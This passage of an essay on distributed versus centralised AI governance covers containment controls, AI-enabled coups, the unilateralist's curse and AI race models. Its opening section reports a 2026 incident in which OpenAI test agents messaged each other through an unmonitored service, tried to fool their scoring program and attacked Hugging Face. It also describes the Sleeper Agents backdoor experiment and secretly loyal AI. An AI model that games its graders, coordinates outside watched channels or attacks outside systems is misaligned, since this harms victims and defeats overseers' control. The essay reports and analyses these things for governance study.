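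Tomašev and colleagues think such a group could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can watch and regulate what agents send one another, while the reasoning inside one system is opaque. This is an advantage for distributed AI if the agents use only the channels that people are watching. In July 2026, hundreds of agents at OpenAI used some channels that people weren't watching.

### The attack on Hugging Face

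OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit security flaws. It meant to keep the agents apart, and it had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use. The research organisation METR investigated what happened with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

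Nobody had told the agents to do this. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they looked for ways to fool the program that scored their work. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report puts more emphasis on their search for the answers.

The agents had communicated through a shared internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI had missed chances to stop them. In May, agents had already used the service to leave one another notes. In late June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, but they decided the test could continue. After a breakdown in early July, OpenAI fixed some of the service's weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July, before its incident managers understood that the messages mattered.

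AI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, and disclosed it on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were probably involved. It told Hugging Face that day, announced the finding the next day, and later shut down the models concerned.

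Opponents of distribution can point out that the connections between agents caused much of the harm. METR found that the agents did things together that they could not have done alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent became an organiser and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. The attackers tried many approaches at once and copied what worked, the same advantages that supporters of distribution want for society.

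But this was not a failure of decentralised governance. One company owned the agents, ran them on shared infrastructure and decided to continue after the warnings, and one unreleased model drove most of the attack. The incident is strong evidence that many connected AIs can be dangerous, but much weaker evidence about the effect of having many independent decision-makers.

Supporters can reply that Hugging Face, an independent organisation, made the attack public first. It did not need OpenAI's permission to investigate, call the police or publish. The two companies could also compare evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced some of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found, which helped establish that both were investigating the same attack. If OpenAI had owned the target as well, discovering the attack would have depended on an organisation that had already misjudged several warnings.

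This is good but limited evidence for independent detection. Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was the victim, and it acted after the agents had got in. A harm that nobody outside could see, such as an AI secretly altering its own test results, might have gone unreported. OpenAI's monitoring also raised a new alarm on 19 July about activity inside its own systems, so OpenAI might have discovered the attack without Hugging Face's announcement, though probably later.

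The outside review was also less independent than Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI invited the investigators, set the period they would examine and could remove confidential information from their report. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions. The Decoder reports that METR has since documented 44 incidents of AI agents misbehaving at major developers, and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

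### Limiting the spread, and the price

Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. OpenAI's report recommends several overlapping controls that work independently. If three controls each miss 10% of attacks independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if half of the attacks each control misses exploit a weakness all three share, about one in twenty gets through, even though each control still misses only 10%. A network therefore needs different kinds of protection, each of which has drawbacks.

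Compartments keep a failure in one part of the network. Tomašev and colleagues propose barriers between groups of agents, so that an agent that runs programs can only reach one that handles data through a slow, closely monitored gateway. An overlooked connection can easily defeat such a design, as OpenAI's shared software service shows. Compartments also keep help out, as the five healthy banks showed, and complete isolation would make most agents useless. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that a sandbox economy, a separate set of markets where AI agents trade with one another, needs some contact with the human economy to have any value. Every such contact is another possible route for a failure to escape.

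Rate limits restrict how often agents can act or send messages. If every compromised agent compromises two more every ten minutes, one becomes 729 within an hour. If a limit allows this only every half hour, one becomes nine within an hour, and reaching 729 takes three hours. The limit also slows legitimate work and urgent warnings. The extra time helps only if somebody notices the problem. At OpenAI, about three days passed between the first message on the agents' main message board and the attack on Hugging Face.

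A circuit breaker automatically tightens the limits when it detects a warning sign, much as a stock exchange halts trading during a crash. The sign might be a sudden rise in messages between agents, or a group taking an unusual share of the computing power. Tomašev and colleagues would start by slowing down particular agents or raising the price of their transactions, and pause all non-essential activity only if necessary. People would then examine the cause before the system resumed. Tomašev and colleagues also want to keep the triggers secret and change them, because a clever agent could stay just below a known threshold. But members of a democratic network would then have to accept interruptions under rules they cannot see.

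Using several suppliers reduces the chance that everyone fails at once. Suppose each software supplier has a 5% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If 100 members use the same supplier, there is a 5% chance that all of them are exposed. If they divide equally among five suppliers whose flaws are independent, the chance that all 100 are exposed falls to about one in three million, but the chance that at least one group of 20 is exposed rises to 23%. If the flaw can spread from those 20 to the other members through messages, the network has become less safe, because an attacker has five ways in instead of one. Diversity therefore works best with compartments that limit spread between groups. It also costs money, since the network has to test five products and make them work together.

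When other defences fail, members need to be able to disconnect from the network. Stopping one agent may not be enough if it has already handed parts of its task to others, so Tomašev and colleagues want the system to keep track of all delegated work. A water plant that disconnects its AI also needs staff who can run the plant by hand. They will lose that skill unless the company pays for regular practice, and the manual equipment will stand idle most of the time. Without this preparation, a manager might hesitate to disconnect because a guaranteed loss of water looks worse than a possible attack.

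A central switch can disconnect everyone quickly, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people or the AI agents themselves could capture the infrastructure behind it. They could then disable the protections or use them as a weapon. If each plant has its own switch, nobody can shut down the whole country's water system by seizing one control room. But a runaway agent may keep running in any plant whose manager waits too long to disconnect.

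## Dispersed control as a check on the seizure of power

A small group might capture more than a central off-switch. Whoever has sole control of the most capable AI might take over a whole country, and some supporters of distributed governance consider this the strongest reason to spread control. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked European experts on AI policy which risks to democratic societies worried them most. Concentration of power came first with 55%, ahead of disinformation with 46%, but only 22 experts took part in that round, so the gap is about two people.

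### Why rulers have needed other people

Anyone who seizes power illegally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, officials have to pass on orders and pay salaries, and workers have to keep the electricity running. In March 1920, troops took Berlin and the politician Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor of Germany. Senior officials refused to carry out his orders, a general strike cut off the city's power and transport, and he gave up within days. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and that coup failed too.

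AI could remove this check in steps. At first, officers and officials would use it to work faster, and the work would still stop if they refused to do it. Once AI could do the work without them, a leader could dismiss anyone who refused. By the time machines did most of the work of soldiers, clerks and engineers, a general strike would stop very little. All of this could happen with AI under human control, and the danger is greatest when AI does exactly what its owner wants.

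Replacing many people with copies of one model also replaces many decisions with one. Suppose a coup needs at least six of ten army units, and each commander independently has a 30% chance of obeying an illegal order. The plotters then have about a 5% chance of getting enough units. If a single AI model with the same 30% chance of obeying commands all ten units, their chance rises to 30%. If five unrelated models command two units each, it is 16%. If the plotters have trained the only model to obey them, success is close to certain. Real commanders watch one another and tend to join whichever side seems to be winning, so 5% is probably too low for people, but they are still harder to win over than copies of a single program.

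### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy.

| Route | Who could take it | Example | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | A head of state or a general | A president replaces reluctant officers with AIs that obey only the president | Rules, fixed before deployment, that AIs in government must follow the law and refuse to help with a coup |
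| Secret loyalty | The leaders of an AI developer | Military robots pass every security test and later turn on the government | Audits for hidden loyalties, and several independent suppliers |
| Exclusive access | A few executives or officials | A small group alone has AI that is far better than people at hacking, weapons design and political strategy | Sharing the most capable systems with several parties |

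Researchers have already built a simple version of the main component of the second route, though that route may sound the most far-fetched. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer can hide a conditional behaviour that later training fails to remove, though this is still far from a robot army that someone secretly controls.

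Buying military AI from several developers limits how much of an army one dishonest developer could control, but it may not limit it enough. Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so a developer that supplied a fifth of the army might still be dangerous. Sharing the most capable AI systems lets a court, a legislature or a rival company notice and resist a plot, but it also gives more people the means to do harm.

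In a comment on *AI-Enabled Coups*, one reader argued that a human plotter would make it easier for an AI to seize power for itself. The plotter would have to trust the AI with the takeover and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. If so, safeguards against human coups would also reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could lose control of their society even if nobody tried to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. Competition would push companies and governments to replace people with AI wherever it was cheaper or better. People would still vote and buy things, but with less and less influence. The effects could also reinforce one another.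 For example, companies that no longer needed workers could spend their profits on lobbying for laws that weakened workers further.

AI could weaken workers' leverage over government by changing where tax revenue comes from. If a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages and a general strike cuts that income by a third, it loses 20% of its revenue and has to negotiate. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and wages provide only 6%, the same strike costs it 2%. Many political scientists think governments funded by oil are less accountable for a similar reason. Norway is an encouraging exception, but it was a well-established democracy before it found oil. Countries that want to follow its example would need to secure their institutions before AI replaces most work.

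Decentralisation by itself doesn't solve this problem, because power could be spread among many organisations while most people had none. Twenty competing companies could make people unnecessary as easily as one, and perhaps faster, since any company that kept paying people for work AI did more cheaply would lose business to the others.

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017), in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, proposed to give people a new source of bargaining power. They expected that once AI fully surpassed people, human skills might have little or no economic value while the returns on capital became enormous, so everyone would need to own some capital. On what they call Inheritance Day, society would begin a one-time, gradual distribution of tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. The diagnosis is plausible, but a right to part of an asteroid has value only if courts and police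 enforce it, and they would have less reason to do so for people whose cooperation they no longer needed. Poor people might also sell their rights early and cheaply.

### One project or several

Some plans for AI governance would merge the West's leading developers into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would change. Hadshar and Davidson wrote it before their work on coups, so the two works are not independent opinions.

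They think a merger would concentrate power in three ways. The merged project would have no Western rival with both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct, so secret loyalties would be easier to hide. It would be under less pressure to sell its best systems, so everybody else would have weaker AI. And it would probably work more closely with the American government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to several. The project could promise to sell access and submit to outside checks, but its leaders could break those promises, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive.

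The effect of merging projects on information security is harder to judge. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on them. But it would also attract more determined attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready, and a very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones combined. If five projects each had an independent 4% chance of having their model stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18%, so a single project would be safer if its own risk were below 18%. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which would have the skill and a stronger reason to try. A merger would also reduce races between Western companies, though it might intensify the race with China.

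Forethought concludes that the overall effect of a merger is very unclear, but probably harmful because it would concentrate power. That guess depends on how likely one thinks an AI takeover is. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many other researchers do. Suppose that a merger would remove a tenth of the takeover risk but add two percentage points to the risk of a human dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the takeover risk at 10% would expect the merger to reduce it by only one point, so the merger would increase the total risk. Someone who agrees about everything else but puts the takeover risk at 50% would expect a reduction of five points, which outweighs the added risk of dictatorship.

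How AI projects are run may matter more than how many there are. Forethought describes a central project that would do only the initial training and safety tests, then share slightly less capable models with private companies to adapt and sell. Alternatively, several projects could continue but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. Another rule would require the leading project to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. This would limit its lead during a slow takeoff, but during a fast one, a model that far behind might do little to check the leader's power.

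Forethought has also examined international projects, including one modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members had votes in proportion to their investment, which at first gave the American member about 61%. Important decisions also needed the support of partners with another 12.5%, so the largest member could not decide alone. A coalition could adopt a similar voting rule for AGI, but it would also have to stop the country that housed the computers from ignoring the result. That country might use AGI to overpower the other members, a danger that Intelsat's satellites did not pose.

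### The case for many AIs

Even with several competing projects, most people would have no part in any of them. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, wants far more people to have access to AI. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, he contrasts a "Singleton", one extremely powerful AI built by the most trustworthy people, who were also the first to build one, with a "Plural" world in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI. Safety comes from excellent design in the first world, and from people and AIs being able to check one another in the second.

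In *Plural AI*, an interview from November 2026, Naam groups AI with the printing press and the internet rather than with nuclear weapons. In 1501, Pope Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils and called for full control over the presses. Naam thinks the Pope was right to fear for the Church, because Martin Luther soon used printing to help break its monopoly. Naam, whose family lived under a dictatorship in Egypt, regards concentrated power as the greatest risk. He also thinks that AI has no natural monopoly, since customers can switch between models more easily than between operating systems. In his view, competing closed models would already help, and open-weight models would help further.

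The comparison with printing is weaker than it looks. Printing undermined censorship, but a press could not choose what to print or break into another printer's workshop, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face did something comparable without instructions. Naam accepts that software intrusions will get worse in the near term because attackers adapt faster than defenders, but he expects defence to win in the long run. He also notes that many attackers already use closed commercial models after getting round their safeguards, so keeping weights secret does not fully protect against attacks.

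Naam said he would change his preference if he really believed that an AI model by itself "could pose a material extinction risk". Many of his opponents already believe this. But the test is too narrow, because wide access could be disastrous even if no model threatened humanity by itself, for example if a thousand small groups could each use a harmless-looking model to help make a pathogen. Naam responds to concerns about misuse by arguing that the proposed controls themselves raise the risk of totalitarianism. They may, but anyone who accepts this still has to compare that risk with the risk of misuse.

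Peterson and colleagues instead regard civilisation as an existing superintelligence, made of people and machines and far more capable than any individual. It has no single goal that somebody could get wrong. When people trade and cooperate voluntarily, it tends, imperfectly, towards changes that leave some people better off and nobody worse off. They would rather strengthen this process than replace it with an AI built around one definition of human happiness. The argument is attractive as long as people have something to trade, so it needs a remedy such as Inheritance Day.

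Peterson and colleagues also try to solve a problem that many advocates of decentralisation avoid. Somebody has to watch for small laboratories making biological weapons, but a government that can watch every laboratory can also watch its critics. They compare three kinds of monitoring. Ordinary top-down surveillance invites abuse. Letting citizens watch the authorities in return could hold abuses in check, but nobody would have much privacy. In the third kind, a decentralised network of software agents would do the monitoring and reveal information to people only when it met criteria agreed in advance.

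An American programme called ThinThread was an early experiment in this direction. William Binney, then a senior official at the National Security Agency, designed it to encrypt data about individuals until a judge found good reason to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001, and a similar system without those protections eventually replaced it. One agency could therefore drop the safeguards without anyone else's consent. A decentralised network run by several independent organisations could make that harder, but Peterson and colleagues say it would be difficult to build. It would also need computers that are hard to break into. Most of the necessary techniques date from the 1960s and 1970s, but the world's software rests on less secure foundations that would be expensive to replace.

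### Who owns the computers and who commands the army

Giving many groups copies of a model does not disperse power if one group owns most of the computers. Suppose that ten organisations have the same model, but one can run a million copies at once and the others 10,000 each. The largest can run 92% of the total. Its nine rivals can inspect the model and criticise how it is used, which has some value, but they could not match it in a contest. Many of them might rent their computers from it, and it could then cut them off.

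Economic pressures also favour concentration, though perhaps not a complete monopoly. Forethought argues that if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. Laws against monopolies also help prevent one. But having two or three projects gives the public little protection if they share investors, buy chips from the same supplier or agree not to expose one another. A network should therefore count the owners of computing power as well as its voting members.

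Control of the armed forces is even harder to disperse, because they must take orders from someone. If military AIs obey the president alone, the president can use them to stage a coup. The law could instead require the president, a leader of parliament and a senior judge to approve any major order. If each had an independent 5% chance of agreeing to an illegal order, all three would agree about once in 8,000 attempts. If they belonged to the same faction, the chance of all three agreeing could be close to 5%. Each extra approval also makes lawful defence less reliable. If each of the three were independently out of reach 5% of the time, the army would be unable to get a valid order about 14% of the time.

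A country could go further and require millions of citizens to approve military orders with personal digital keys. This would be very difficult to organise, and an enemy could attack before the approvals were counted. Dispersing control is therefore most useful for preventing anyone from building or commanding an army with secret loyalties, and much less useful for commanding the country's own army in war.

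### The dangers of weak authority

Too little central power can be as dangerous as too much. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that liberty survives only where the state and society are both strong. A state that is too strong for its society becomes despotic, while one that is too weak leaves people at the mercy of warlords, gangs or oppressive local customs.

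*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) applies this to AI. According to the summary in *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?*, AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. East Germany's secret police had too few officers to watch every citizen at once. A government with AGI could analyse everyone's messages, movements and payments. On the other side, companies, criminals or rich individuals could gain abilities that only governments used to have, and a state that could not restrain them would lose its authority. The recommended remedies include AI that supports human oversight, technical limits on surveillance and a right to appeal to a person against an AI's decision.

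The framework gives a good reason to doubt that dispersal is always safer. If a drug gang has better drones than the police, giving every group in the country access to more capable AI could make ordinary people less free, even though power is less concentrated. The same policy could protect people in a country whose government already dominates everyone else. The framework shows in which direction a country might leave the corridor, but it doesn't measure how close the country is to leaving. Two governments could both claim to be in the middle of the corridor while one was giving its police sweeping powers and the other was losing control of its streets.

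### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

The options discussed so far all leave control with some group of people, but in November 2026 a public argument broke out over whether people should keep the final decisions at all. It began on the 25th, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI.

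The evidence was weaker than the headline, which used the phrase "surrendering human free will". In the article, critics warn that the view could lead to a loss of free will. The account of opinion inside Anthropic comes from unnamed people familiar with its internal discussions, and describes a consensus "among some employees", which could mean a few or many. Mills also cites an old company slide that mentions a "utopia ruled by god in a box". In a longer version of the text, the phrase appears in brackets in a question about the next 5, 10 or 15 years, so it may have been partly a joke.

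The remaining evidence is Amodei's public remarks. In February he said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and in a 2024 essay he described one possible future economy in which AIs distribute resources. Mills also notes Amodei's view that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. These remarks support the claim that he would hand some important tasks over to AI, but they don't show that he wants AI to govern.

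Amodei rejected that idea the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He wrote that autocrats have always claimed to decide better and faster than democracies, and that even if they did, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination in exchange. He thinks the same argument rules out government by AI. He has mixed views on automating particular tasks, such as driving or designing drugs. He would limit how far AI builds its own successors without human supervision, and might slow some uses to protect jobs. He also thinks governments, companies, society as a whole and individual consumers should each settle some of these questions, rather than leaving them to a single decision-maker.

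Amodei's rivals had also been advocating human control. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have "agency over the future", and Meta's Alexandr Wang opposed a "handover" of society to AI. Amodei accused some AI chiefs of repeating slogans without making different products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. All of these leaders have commercial interests. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) notes that Anthropic had gone public only the week before, and that its shares fell below their first-day price on the day of the dispute. What the companies let their systems do is better evidence of their views than their leaders' statements about human agency.

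In September, Amodei had given a more specific answer about who should govern AI when CBS asked whether he would give up the technology to the government. He replied that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He preferred oversight, or some kind of joint governance, by several elected governments, though he was unsure about "handing over" the company. This preference extends the case for dispersing control to states, and elected governments would give at least some of the people affected a say. But he expected this to take years, and he has also written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Until such an arrangement exists, Anthropic continues to make the decisions. The experts consulted by Ojanen and colleagues saw a similar gap in Europe, where they thought greater citizen participation was desirable but less likely to happen.

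Some people who work on AI safety openly defend a limited handover of state power to AIs, though they reject the idea that AIs should replace humanity or override its interests. They argue that a government exists to provide services such as public order and fair redistribution, and that if trustworthy AIs could provide these better than politicians, people would benefit from letting them do so. In the most modest version, the machines in an army would be loyal to democracy itself and refuse illegal orders from anyone, as good soldiers do now, because any person who commands an army of obedient machines might misuse it. Bolder versions would let voters elect an AI as president, or let citizens' AI delegates make the laws.

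The modest version directly addresses who commands the army, and resembles the rule against helping with coups that Davidson and colleagues recommend. Its weakness is that somebody has to train the machines and test their loyalty, and a mistake could be permanent. Citizens can overrule a delegate or vote out an AI president only if the machines that enforce the law accept the result. An AI that refuses every unlawful order also has to decide what is lawful when a parliament and a president disagree, which gives it a great deal of power even if it never seeks any. Using several independently built models, with human courts to settle disputes between them, would reduce the risk from a single hidden flaw.

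Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks may also be hard to maintain. Castro (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry finds it increasingly difficult to keep the two apart. A government could automate its tax offices, then its police patrols and then its army's supply lines, each for good reasons. It might then have nobody left who could refuse an illegal order, even though no parliament had ever voted to hand over power. To keep that check, a country would have to reserve some of these jobs for people even where AI did them better, and pay the extra cost.

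## What happens when many actors can each act alone

Dispersed control guards against coups by giving more people the power to block an action, as soldiers can by refusing an illegal order. But it can also give more people the power to act without anyone else's agreement. If ten laboratories could each release a dangerous model, nine careful ones could not stop the tenth. "Decentralised" can therefore mean either that any actor may proceed alone or that every actor has to agree.

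### Approval by any and approval by all

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) showed in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that the way an organisation combines its members' judgements affects which mistakes it makes. Suppose that two evaluators each approve 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If either can approve a project alone, 96% of good projects pass, because both evaluators reject a good one only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But 36% of bad projects also pass, because both reject a bad one only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). If both have to approve, only 4% of bad projects pass, but only 64% of good ones do.

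A committee can also require a number of approvals between one and all. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, analysed how much consensus is best. Five evaluators with the same approval rates would give these results:

| Approvals needed | Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 67% |
| 2 of 5 | 99% | 26% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 6% |
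| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.03% |

If good and bad projects are equally common, raising the requirement from three approvals to four blocks four good projects for every bad one. That is worth doing if a bad project does more than four times as much harm as a good one does good. Raising it from four to five blocks 64 good projects for every bad one. Blocking that many good projects would be absurd for a city's fraud filter, but it could be reasonable when the project is a model that might help somebody kill millions of people.

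The main arguments for distributing control support different rules. A society has more ways to respond to a shock if many actors can try things without permission, as Hugging Face did when it disclosed the attack on its systems. It is safer from reckless releases if several parties have to consent. A network could let any member test a repair or raise an alarm, but require several members to agree before anyone publishes the water-plant model. It would still have to decide which rule covers each action, and some actions are hard to classify. For example, switching off an AI looks cautious, but it could harm patients if a hospital depends on the AI.

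### The unilateralist's curse

Letting each actor proceed alone becomes more dangerous as the number of actors grows, even if they all mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide the risks are too great. The twentieth makes a more optimistic estimate and releases the particles, which changes the climate for everyone.

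In their model, an act would do more harm than good, but each actor can only estimate its value. Let p be the chance that any one actor wrongly thinks the act is beneficial. If N actors judge independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 1%, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 5% for five actors and 63% for 100. An error rate of 1% is optimistic when the decision is close. If the harm is only as large as the typical error in people's estimates, p is about 16%, and with four actors the chance is about 50%.

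A majority vote among the same 100 people would almost never approve the act, because the result depends on the typical judgement. When each person can act alone, the result depends on the most optimistic judgement, which becomes less reliable as more independent judges are added. Correlated errors, which make a jury less reliable, therefore weaken the unilateralist's curse. If all 100 actors followed one AI adviser with a 1% chance of misjudging the act, the chance that anyone went ahead would stay at 1%, but if the adviser was wrong, all 100 would go ahead.

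For example, many people could have introduced rabbits to the Australian countryside. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, expecting that a few rabbits could do little harm, and they became one of the country's worst pests.

Giving every member a veto reverses the curse rather than removing it, because one member's mistake can then block a useful action. If 100 members must all approve a useful repair and each has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is a 63% chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues give the United Nations Security Council as an example, because any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution.

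### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which well-meaning actors should be less willing to act, or to block others, on their own judgement. They discuss several ways to follow it.

The actors can share their evidence and reasoning, which may end the disagreement. But the evidence may be too dangerous to share, and people who have seen the same facts can still disagree.

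Actors who cannot communicate can correct for their own optimism. A careful bidder at an auction offers less than the item seems to be worth, because the winner is often whoever overestimated it most. A laboratory could similarly ask what it would mean if it were the only one that wanted to release a model. In one example, the true values of projects and the errors in people's estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, they should go ahead if their estimate is above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 if two people can act, and to 1 if four can.

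The actors can also leave the decision to a law, a vote or one person. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because tall people are not especially optimistic. American microbiologists set a precedent in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

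Somebody must decide who takes part in a vote. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case where three actors could carry out a project and two of them favour it, while almost all of the millions of people it would affect are opposed. A vote among the three would also be skewed, because it would leave out anyone who had thought the project unwise and so never developed the ability to carry it out. A vote among AI laboratories would have the same flaw, because it would leave out most people who think nobody should build AGI. This is a good reason to make governance democratic as well as decentralised.

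All these remedies assume that the actors want what is best for everyone. A company that expects a large profit from a release may go ahead even if it knows that others consider the release harmful.

### When caution is the mistake

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, an American military analyst, gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most others with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them was wrong. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, the public would have learned later how badly the war was going.

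Bostrom and colleagues reply that he could have imagined a wider electorate, including the citizens whose government was misleading them. They also suspect that people remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, but they concede that past unilateral action may have benefited humanity on balance, because the pressure to conform was often too strong.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, holds that this pressure is still strong. It argues that a general rule of conformity would slow progress, and that people should oppose a risky act with specific evidence of harm. Its heroes include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. Petrov's case supports a narrower conclusion. Because he prevented a possible attack, it shows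 the value of letting one person refuse to act, but it gives no reason to let one person launch an attack.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) explains why the curse often does little damage. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, even if rivals would not, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. Society often lets individuals be too optimistic and relies on institutions to correct them. Armstrong thinks the curse is serious where those institutions are missing or poorly prepared, as with rare disasters, weakly regulated activities and new technologies. He put future AI in all three groups. Regulation has since narrowed this institutional gap in Europe, but later testing cannot undo an open release.

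### Racing to the precipice

Competition gives laboratories a reason to take risks even when they judge those risks correctly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

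The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and it now runs an extra risk ε in those cases, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(en)

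or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. More teams mean less safety because each team wins less often and so has less to lose from making its own AI dangerous, while the gain from moving ahead stays the same.

The next table shows the risk of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
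| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because teams have more reason to cut corners when they know a rival is close than when they don't know how close the race is. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes only enough precautions to make overtaking unattractive to the second team. Its safety level equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. If e = 1 and the lead is 0.3, the safety level is 0.3 and the leader's AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

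More teams can also make the race safer in one situation, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks. With μ = 10, the risk falls from 1.3% for two teams to 0.5% for five, because a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

Enmity strongly affects these figures. Halving it to 0.5 lowers the risk for five teams that know nothing from 60% to 20%, and without it they would take full precautions. The model also assumes that safety never helps a team win, though customers might prefer a reliable product, and that each team chooses once and cannot make agreements or respond to rivals. However, it also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the losers' systems were dangerous too, adding teams could be worse than the formulas suggest.

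People seem to take more risks when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants ran imaginary companies. A safe choice moved a company forward one step and cost money, while an unsafe one moved it 1.5 steps and raised its risk of a setback. Falling behind led participants to choose unsafe development. The planned comparison between levels of risk did not support the researchers' hypothesis. A setback harmed only the company that took the risk, so the experiment does not show how people would behave if one company's mistake could ruin everyone. When language models played the same game, they followed more extreme strategies and varied less than people, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

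### When rivals can respond to each other

Real companies watch one another and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and can adjust their speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing or constant risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

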